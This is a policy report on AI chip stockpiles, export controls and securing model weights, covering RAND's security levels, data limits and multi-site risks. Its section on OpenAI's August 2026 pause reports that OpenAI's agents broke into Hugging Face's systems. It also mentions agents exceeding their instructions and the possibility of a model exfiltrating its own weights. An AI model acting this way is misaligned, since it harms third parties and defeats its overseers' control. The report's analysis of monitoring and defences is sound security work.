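| Wear on buildings and power equipment | – | 0.4 |
| Interest | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | – | 0.7 |
| Rental income | – | −9.4 |
| Net cost | 2.6 | −4.1 |

Storing the chips in a warehouse would be cheaper only if the rental price fell below about $1.90 an hour. Customers would want compensation for the risk of recall, but a 20 per cent discount would cost $1.9 billion over the two years, still less than the warehouse. The recalled chips would also already be running, while the stored ones would need 200 megawatts of powered space, which might be harder to find than the chips.

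One advantage of stored chips is that they would add to the country's total if deliveries stopped, whereas recalled chips would have to come from other users. A B300 system has reportedly sold in China for nearly five times the price elsewhere, which gives some idea of what the extra chips could be worth. If a cut-off made the stored chips worth that multiple of their purchase price, the reserve would break even with about a 15 per cent chance of a cut-off within the two years. If the same multiple applied to their reduced value, the chance would have to be about 40 per cent.

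While chips are scarce, stored chips may lose less value than the long-run trend suggests. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. An owner who put H100s in storage in October would still have had valuable chips in March, but would have lost the rent for those months.

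A small reserve of spares for secure government sites makes more sense. Based on Meta's failure data, a cluster of 100,000 chips might lose at most about 9,000 a year. Replacing two years of losses at that rate would take 18,000 spares, which would cost about $720 million if they were B300s. The spares could go into racks that already had power and cooling.

### What Chinese companies bought before the controls

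Chinese companies have built up large stocks of chips, parts and machines in the past few years, mostly to get ahead of American restrictions.

| Item | Quantity | When | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 chips | at least 1 million delivered | by April 2025 | about a year, on analysts' forecasts |
| HBM | 13 million stacks | mostly late 2024 | about two years |
| Logic dies made by TSMC | 2–2.9 million | by 2024 | until about mid-2026, on a 2025 forecast |
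| Chipmaking tools | $7.3 billion bought by Huawei alone | 2024 | many years, with spare parts |

Asia Times reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies ordered $12–16 billion of H20 chips in the first quarter of 2025, just before Washington blocked their sale. Some of these orders probably reflected ordinary demand for AI services. The stock was forecast to last a year, but this was never clearly tested because Washington agreed in August to license sales again.

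The memory purchases were more obviously a response to controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, 7 million of them between the control's announcement on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance on 31 December. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly Huawei used this memory assumes that the company received 80 per cent of it. An Ascend 910B takes four of these stacks, a 910C takes eight, and packaging ruins a fifth of them. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from the stock:

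received: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

left: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock of foreign memory in 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025, so it may have lasted longer than forecast.

Huawei got the TSMC dies by evading American rules, which already barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies. TrendForce reports a CSIS estimate of over 2 million, enough for 1 million 910Cs. If the $500 million paid for all the dies, each cost $170–250, depending on the estimate.

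Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older Korean memory.

These stocks were useful because the supplies of dies and memory roughly matched. On the higher count, Huawei had enough dies for 1.45 million 910Cs and enough memory for 1.3 million, before packaging losses. The stocks also gave Chinese suppliers time to prepare replacements. SMIC expanded its logic production enough to take over from TSMC, but CXMT's memory production was still too small when the foreign stock ran low. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, less than a sixth of what China had stockpiled.

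Prices of Chinese AI chips have risen sharply as stocks of high-bandwidth memory have shrunk. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that in September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new 950DT card, 20–50 per cent more than two months earlier. Even the price of the older 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to over 110,000.

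*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen within a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but the price rises in September also suggest a memory shortage.

Chipmaking tools are the most valuable thing to stockpile because they keep producing chips. SemiAnalysis says Huawei went from buying almost none in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest customer for them in 2024. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, though it still wasn't on the list in September 2025. SemiAnalysis wants tighter controls, but these purchases also show that controls can lead companies to buy restricted tools sooner.

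### Why advance warning leads to stockpiling

A company that expects a ban can compare the cost of buying early with the cost of being caught short. Suppose a part costs $100 and would lose $20 of its value in storage, but would be worth $300 after a ban. If *p* is the chance of a ban, buying early pays when

*p* × $200 > (1 − *p*) × $20, or *p* > 9 per cent.

Even a fairly unlikely ban can therefore justify a large order. A leak or an official hint raises *p* while the part is still legal to buy. The plan to restrict HBM leaked in August 2024, four months before the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Suppliers also have a reason to sell quickly. Samsung, for example, had struggled to sell its memory to Western AI chip designers and was about to lose its Chinese customers.

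A sudden rule, such as the letter that blocked the H20 in April 2025, leaves buyers no time to stockpile. But surprise becomes less effective with each use, because buyers learn to expect more bans and keep permanent stocks. Earlier rules may partly explain the million H20s already delivered.

An American rule restricting sales of chipmaking tools can give Chinese companies time to stockpile before other countries follow. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies placed rush orders for years' worth of equipment with Japanese and Dutch suppliers, whose governments often followed the United States six months later or not at all. Several Japanese suppliers were getting well over 40 per cent of their revenue from China. Allies could prevent much of this stockpiling by privately agreeing to start their restrictions on the same date, but the plan may not stay secret for long if several governments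 and their industries know about it.

### The Hoover Institution's case for a limited reserve

In 2023 a working group at Stanford University's Hoover Institution considered whether the United States should stockpile chips as it does oil. In a chapter of the group's report, *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, Ford starts with the International Energy Agency's rule that member countries hold oil equal to 90 days of net imports. He thinks chips are a poor fit for this model. Oil keeps well and one barrel is much like another, whereas the chip industry makes 200,000–300,000 product lines at any one time. Ford doubts that stocking even the 50 most common types would help much. Advanced chips are also expensive, and they lose value as better ones appear.

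Governments can also manage stockpiles badly. Ford cites the American reserve of masks and other medical equipment, which officials barely refilled over the years because the money went to other priorities. He thinks memory would be easier to store than logic chips, because several suppliers make interchangeable products to common standards. That is true of ordinary memory but much less so of HBM.

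Ford would prefer companies to hold more stock themselves. He suggests a 25 per cent tax credit on chips that manufacturers of cars, aircraft, weapons and other equipment keep for more than 45 days. When the armed forces bought a weapon, they would also buy enough chips for its whole service life. He also considers a "smart" buffer of a few hundred million dollars. A private operator would run it by buying and selling common chips in normal times. In a crisis, the stock would go to defence and essential services under rationing rules the government had drawn up beforehand.

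The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* endorses the tax credit and advance military purchases, but says only that the smart reserve deserves further study.

In one respect, AI chips fit the oil model better than Ford's argument suggests, because a few designs provide most of the world's AI compute. But his point about falling value applies more strongly to AI chips than to ordinary ones, at least outside a shortage. At the trend rate, a 25 per cent credit wouldn't cover even one year's loss of value on a B300. Still, a $300 million smart buffer would hold 7,500 B300s, many more than American forces seem to have needed for language models at the peak of the Iran war.

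### National reserves

The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do not appear to have public reserves of AI chips. Their stockpiling programmes mainly cover minerals and fuel.

The United States has a defence stockpile of metals and other materials, and Congress gave it another $2 billion in July 2025. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a minerals reserve of about $12 billion for manufacturers, financed mostly by a government loan. In 2024, however, the government sold its helium reserve in Texas to a private company.

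In 2017, the Energy Department advised against a federal transformer reserve and recommended relying on utilities to share spares. Its new powers from April 2026 would let it buy transformers, but none of the largest projects it has announced includes buying them.

Japan keeps about 60 days' supply of many rare metals, and more of some. A 2022 law lets its government help companies store materials for making chips. South Korea said in 2023 that it would raise its stocks of important minerals from 54 days' supply to 100. These reserves could keep chipmakers supplied through a few months of Chinese restrictions if plants outside China could turn the minerals into the parts they need.

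Taiwan's reserves are the weakest relative to its importance. Its chip industry association wants strategic stocks of gas and helium like those Tom's Hardware says Japan and the United States already have. More gas storage would probably help Taiwan more than a stock of chips, because fabs could run longer if supplies were cut off.

### How hoarding makes a shortage worse

Hoarding adds to demand when supply is already short. Ford writes that the average lead time for chips rose in early 2021, from 12 weeks to 17 by March and April. Chinese electronics firms, including Huawei, had worsened the shortage by stockpiling chips in case of further American sanctions.

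Longer lead times can increase orders even if nobody needs more chips. Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips a week and keeps enough on order to cover the wait for delivery. When the wait grows from 12 weeks to 17, it needs another 5,000 on order. If it places those extra orders over 13 weeks, it orders 18,000 chips while using 13,000. Its supplier sees orders running 38 per cent above use and can't easily tell how long this will last. In 2021, customers also placed duplicate orders, which inflated the totals further and misled chipmakers into building too much capacity.

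The AI chip rental market showed similar behaviour in early 2026. Customers who had secured chips wouldn't give them up, AI companies renewed leases on old H100s, and cloud firms bought hardware early because they expected prices to rise. SemiAnalysis calls this self-reinforcing, since each early purchase leaves less hardware for everyone else. It also found customers subletting chips, so at least some spare capacity went back into use.

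A government would add to this pressure if it bought its reserve at the wrong time. The 100,000 B300s in the example are under 2 per cent of Nvidia's expected 2026 production, but a million would be about 17 per cent. Buying in a glut would be cheaper and would give chipmakers some protection against a fall in demand. Announcing the size of the reserve in advance would also help, so that chipmakers didn't mistake a single purchase for lasting growth in demand, but rivals would then know how long the reserve could last.

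## How would tighter protection of model weights affect a rapid expansion?

Strong protection of model weights would slow an emergency expansion, especially one that spread a country's best models across many hastily prepared sites. A developer can delete spare copies and restrict access within weeks. The strongest defences also need shielded buildings, new chip features and screened staff, and a government probably couldn't arrange all of these in the 16 months that an emergency gigawatt site might take to build. But leaving these defences out could waste much of the effort, because a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

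### What a thief gains and still lacks

A leading model's weights take up only a few terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run it.

The saving in chips is just as large. A Chinese company can now rent about 760 H100s at one site abroad without an American licence. The largest training run known in mid-2025 was about 80 times what those chips could do in 100 days, so it would have needed

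80 × 760 ≈ 61,000 H100s for 100 days.

Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Even with ten times as many chips per token as DeepSeek used, 760 H100s could process about 32 billion tokens a day. That is more than American forces reportedly used per day at the peak of the Iran war.

Wider use would take more compute. Matching DeepSeek's 776 billion tokens a day would need about 18,000 chips on the same assumption. Training a successor would again require a very large cluster, so the benefit of a theft to a country short of chips would last about one generation of models. It could last longer if the stolen model could do much of the work of AI research, though testing the resulting ideas would still take compute.

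Thiergart (2025) writes in *Security* that a thief could also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies to protect against the most capable states.

Guarding the weights doesn't protect the methods used to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A rival with plenty of chips might gain more from the methods than from the finished weights, but the reverse would be true for one with few chips.

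### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale defines each security level by the attackers it is meant to stop, and each level includes the defences of the levels below it. RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts which attackers could use each one. Eight of the methods were probably beyond criminals and amateurs but within reach of capable states.

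| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and disloyal employees | far fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hacking groups | hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computation |
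| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the SL5 Task Force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state can run more than a hundred SL4 attacks a year, but only a handful of SL5 attacks.

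RAND's upper security levels (SLs) are the least certain. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach with existing technology.

### How the main defences work

Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps because a thief needs only one. A developer that protects its main servers well can still have its model stolen if a researcher keeps a copy on a less secure laptop. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without reading its weights would allow developers to restrict access with less disruption to research.

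Limits on outgoing data exploit the difference in size between a model and its answers. Suppose a site handles 20 billion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, and a hardware limit allows it to send out only that much:

20 billion × 4 bytes = 80 gigabytes a day

2 terabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 25 days to copy the model.

An intruder would have to take over the whole connection for 25 days, which somebody should notice. But a public service handling 776 billion tokens a day would need a limit so high that the same theft could take about 15 hours. The limit therefore works best for models that a company or government uses internally. Both times are somewhat underestimated because the token counts include text that users send in. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a site could send out less data by keeping the model's working notes on site.

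Encrypted computation, or confidential computing, protects weights until the chip uses them, but the protection is incomplete. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's ordinary processor for this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will resist an attacker with physical access to them.

Staff screening and secure buildings guard against threats from people who can get close to the machines. The draft standard requires two fully cleared people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, and one of them must escort every visitor. It also prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, and calls for shielding to block radio signals that could reveal what the chips are doing.

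### What developers have reached

No leading AI company appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3, a few might have begun some SL4 measures, and others were much further behind. This was her personal judgement, and it is a year and a half old.

The companies' commitments are hard to compare. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. Its standard covered criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. An IFP essay from 2025 criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures at a comparable level of risk.

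Work on SL5 is still at the drafting stage, and nobody has publicly shown a working SL5 data centre. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put the group's draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop. NIST has also released a first draft of its own analysis of AI data centre security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

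### What operators can add later

The easiest improvements are changes to software and working rules. The times below are rough estimates, except the one for new chip security features, which Thiergart and colleagues say take years to develop.

| Defence | Adding it to a running site |
|---|---|
| Fewer copies, access logs, two-person approval | weeks to months |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | months, if engineers can move data-heavy work inside the limit |
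| Screened staff | six months or more for the deepest checks |
| Encrypted computation | months on chips that support it, years for stronger versions |
| Shielded rooms and filtered power lines | usually requires a rebuild |

Shielding is hard to add to an existing data centre because it has to enclose the whole room, including the places where pipes, cables and air ducts go through the walls. A working data centre has many of these openings, and the operator would have to shut down part of the site to seal them. IFP wants the government to study which existing buildings it could convert, so even specialists don't yet know how often conversion would work.

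Normal security tools may not suit AI sites either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used on office networks may not handle the volume of data. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious system because they would lose compute.

Published cost estimates are very rough. IFP puts full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars but doesn't give their capacity. The cost of delay is easier to estimate. If a gigawatt of idle hardware costs $500 million a month, a six-month wait for security approval would cost $3 billion.

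There appears to be no public estimate of how much productivity would be lost at SL4 or SL5. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information normal in secret government programmes would be too great a burden on AI companies, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to remote sites.

In an anecdote about the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman said that technicians at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months while secrecy rules kept them from knowing what their calculations were for. After their managers told them, they solved nine in three months. They also improved their methods in that time, so secrecy doesn't account for the whole difference, but it seems to have slowed them a good deal.

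### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

The clearest recent case of security measures slowing AI development was a response to a model's own actions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then barred its most advanced models in research clusters from any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code and reviewed the remaining work task by task.

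On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

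OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. A "significant number" of Astra tasks remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. It later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August, and it began releasing Astra in early September, so the visible delay lasted a matter of weeks.

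OpenAI says its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it checks. For every 100,000 chips running monitored models, the company would need roughly another 20,000 for the monitoring. An emergency programme with a fixed supply of chips would have to take the extra chips from training or from other users.

These measures were mainly meant to stop AI agents from attacking other systems or exceeding their instructions, which agents can do without copying any weights. Weight theft is a different problem, in which a person or a state copies the model, and it can happen while the model is switched off. Some defences, such as isolating networks, help with both problems, and a model that tried to send out its own weights would pose both at once. But the 20 per cent figure is for monitoring what models do, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the cost of SL5.

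The pause also shows the competitive risk of stopping to improve security, since rivals may not wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems.

### One large site or ten commercial ones

A government that borrowed ten commercial data centres could start sooner than one that built a single large site, but it would have more copies of the weights to protect. The table uses an invented figure of 40 people with access at each site and leaves out backups.

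| | One large site | Ten commercial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| People with access | 40 | 400 |
| Links between sites | 0 | 9 to 45 |
| Capacity lost if an attack destroys one site | all of it | a tenth |

Nine links are enough to connect ten sites, while connecting every pair takes 45. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be

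1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

The sites would share software and perhaps suppliers, so their risks wouldn't be fully independent. This dependence would lower the combined figure, but a single software flaw could expose all ten sites. Borrowed sites would probably also start with weaker protection than a purpose-built one.

Spreading computing across several sites makes a physical attack less likely to destroy all of it. If each site had a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, the average loss would be the same with one site or ten, but if the risks were independent, all ten would almost never be lost together. A government more worried about missile strikes than espionage would therefore prefer ten sites.

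#### Training across secure sites

Training one model at several sites creates a sharper conflict. With DiLoCo, the low-traffic training method, sites exchange changes to their weights about every 500 steps, or every 5,000 seconds at ten seconds a step. With each change rounded to 4 bits, an exchange is a quarter the size of the model at two bytes per weight. A link just fast enough for this traffic could therefore carry a full copy of the model in

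4 × 5,000 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

This is true of a model of any size, so no limit on outgoing data can both stop the theft and let the sites train together this way. The operator would have to rely on encrypting the link and guarding both ends. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this would stop a capable state. Their draft would keep each protected group of machines in one building and ban direct network links between groups. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks.

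They suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day. At ten seconds a step, a day contains about 8,600 steps, 17 times DiLoCo's usual interval between exchanges. The sites' copies of the model could drift far apart in that time, and nobody seems to have shown that a leading model can be trained this way.

Spreading computing across many sites is less risky when most of them run weaker models. A government could keep its most capable model at one or two secure sites and send smaller models to the rest. A thief who copied one of the smaller models would gain much less, and commercial sites could still handle routine work.

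#### Security problems in a hurried build

Opening a large site one building at a time would get chips working sooner, but it would put construction crews next to machines that hold model weights. Thousands of people worked at Abilene, and under the draft SL5 rules a fully cleared employee would have to escort any of them who entered the protected area. The operator could reduce the problem by using the first buildings for less sensitive models until construction ended.

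Hurried buying adds another risk, because a programme that took over existing orders would get equipment its security staff hadn't chosen or monitored during manufacture. SL5 rules would probably exclude the Chinese optical modules that many AI data centres use. If the orders included these modules, the operator might have to wait for scarcer replacements or accept a weakness in its network.

### Export licences and open-weight models

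The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

The rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, about a quarter of the largest run known in mid-2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exemption for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, which did not cover exports to places under an arms embargo. Companies that kept the most advanced American models abroad would also have had to meet strict security conditions.

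The government never enforced the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 BIS withdrew a draft meant to cancel parts of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, when it restricted remote access to chips.

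Enforcing the rule would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. Its main practical value was probably in the security conditions it set for weights held abroad. Without those conditions, no licence rule specific to model weights stops a company from putting its best model in a poorly protected foreign data centre, although the company has commercial reasons to be careful.

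The licence requirement didn't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of such a model, because anyone can download it. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model. Improvements in open models therefore reduce the advantage of keeping a closed model's weights secret.

Thiergart argues that security would still matter if Chinese open models caught up, because rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other's training. That is a good reason to protect training systems and data, but a weaker reason for expensive measures that only prevent copying.

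### Exchanging faster power for stronger security

In early 2025 IFP proposed a bargain to raise security without putting careful companies at a disadvantage. The government would create Special Compute Zones, where developers could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It would help finance power plants, speed up permits, and use the Defense Production Act to give the zones' orders for turbines and transformers priority. In return, companies would have to invest in protection against the most sophisticated attackers.

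IFP's case rests on a market failure. Companies pay for security, but the public would bear much of the harm if a hostile state stole a powerful model. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind its rivals. Getting electricity sooner could offset that disadvantage. On the earlier figures, opening a 5-gigawatt site six months sooner would avoid about $15 billion in lost hardware value, which could fund a lot of security.

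The standards IFP lists are a useful start. Several also appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4, including the Pentagon's top certification for contractors and the government's highest security standard for cloud services handling unclassified data. IFP accepts that the standards it lists wouldn't fully protect AI data centres against the most capable states. It wants intelligence agencies to test the sites, help screen employees and track equipment being shipped to them.

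The bargain is less attractive than when IFP proposed it, because many companies now have more trouble getting chips than electricity. A company that can get power elsewhere could ignore the offer. The government might make it more attractive by adding priority for chips, though other buyers would then wait longer.

Security requirements would be difficult to enforce in an emergency. Once a site was running work that the government considered urgent, officials would be reluctant to cut its power over an unfinished security system. They could instead release electricity in stages as each building passed inspection, although the inspections would delay the first machines. They could also take back financial support, as the CHIPS Act allows for semiconductor factories.

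A secure zone protects only the copies inside it. If the developer ran the same model at an ordinary commercial site, a thief could steal it there instead. The security conditions would therefore have to cover every copy of the most capable models, and companies would resist that more strongly than rules for a new site. Companies might also have to stop offering those models through widely distributed public services.

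IFP suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government speed up permits by bypassing environmental reviews and local rules, but it concedes that projects under the act have gone through such reviews until now. Courts might not accept national security as a reason to skip those reviews or override local objections. A 5-gigawatt zone would also concentrate a lot of compute in one area, which would make weights easier to guard but give an attacker a larger physical target.

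The later IFP essay on SL5 suggests starting smaller, with government-funded pilot sites that run models but don't train them. The government would test the security methods there before building anything larger. These sites could also house a model whose developer discovered only after training that it needed SL5 protection. They would add little compute, but a government that had built some before an emergency could keep its most sensitive model there while expanding capacity elsewhere.
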